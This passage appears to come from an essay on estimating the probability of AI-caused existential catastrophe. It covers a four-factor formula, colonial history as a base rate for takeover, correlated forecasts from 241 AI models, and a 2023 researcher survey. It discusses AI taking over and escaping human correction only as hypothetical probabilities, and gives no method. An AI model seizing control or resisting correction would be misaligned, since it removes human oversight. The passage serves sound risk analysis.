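Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, and *p*₃ the chance that its aims are bad for people. If its aims start out good, *p*₄ is the chance that they later go wrong and the AI cannot correct them. Setting all four to 50% gives an overall probability of 19%. Other values reproduce published estimates from 0.01% to 95%, so the formula can help identify which probabilities people disagree about, but it can't establish which values are right.

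Growiec and Prettner write that there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies" for setting these probabilities. That is right for most of them, but contact history offers weak evidence about *p*₂, the chance that a stronger party takes control. It offers no evidence about their later steps, because they count permanent loss of human control as doom, so a takeover by AI with bad aims is doom by definition.

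Galton's problem can also affect forecasts, which may agree because they draw on the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping texts, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Treating their answers as 241 independent opinions would therefore be a bigger mistake than treating 92 colonies as independent conquests.

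People disagree far more. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. These figures already cover every step from building AI to the final outcome, so multiplying them by a colonial base rate would count some uncertainty twice. Dividing them by that rate is more informative. If all the risk came from an AI rival, and people had a 90% chance of losing control to it, the median researcher's 5% would imply a chance of about 5.6% that such a rival ever appears.
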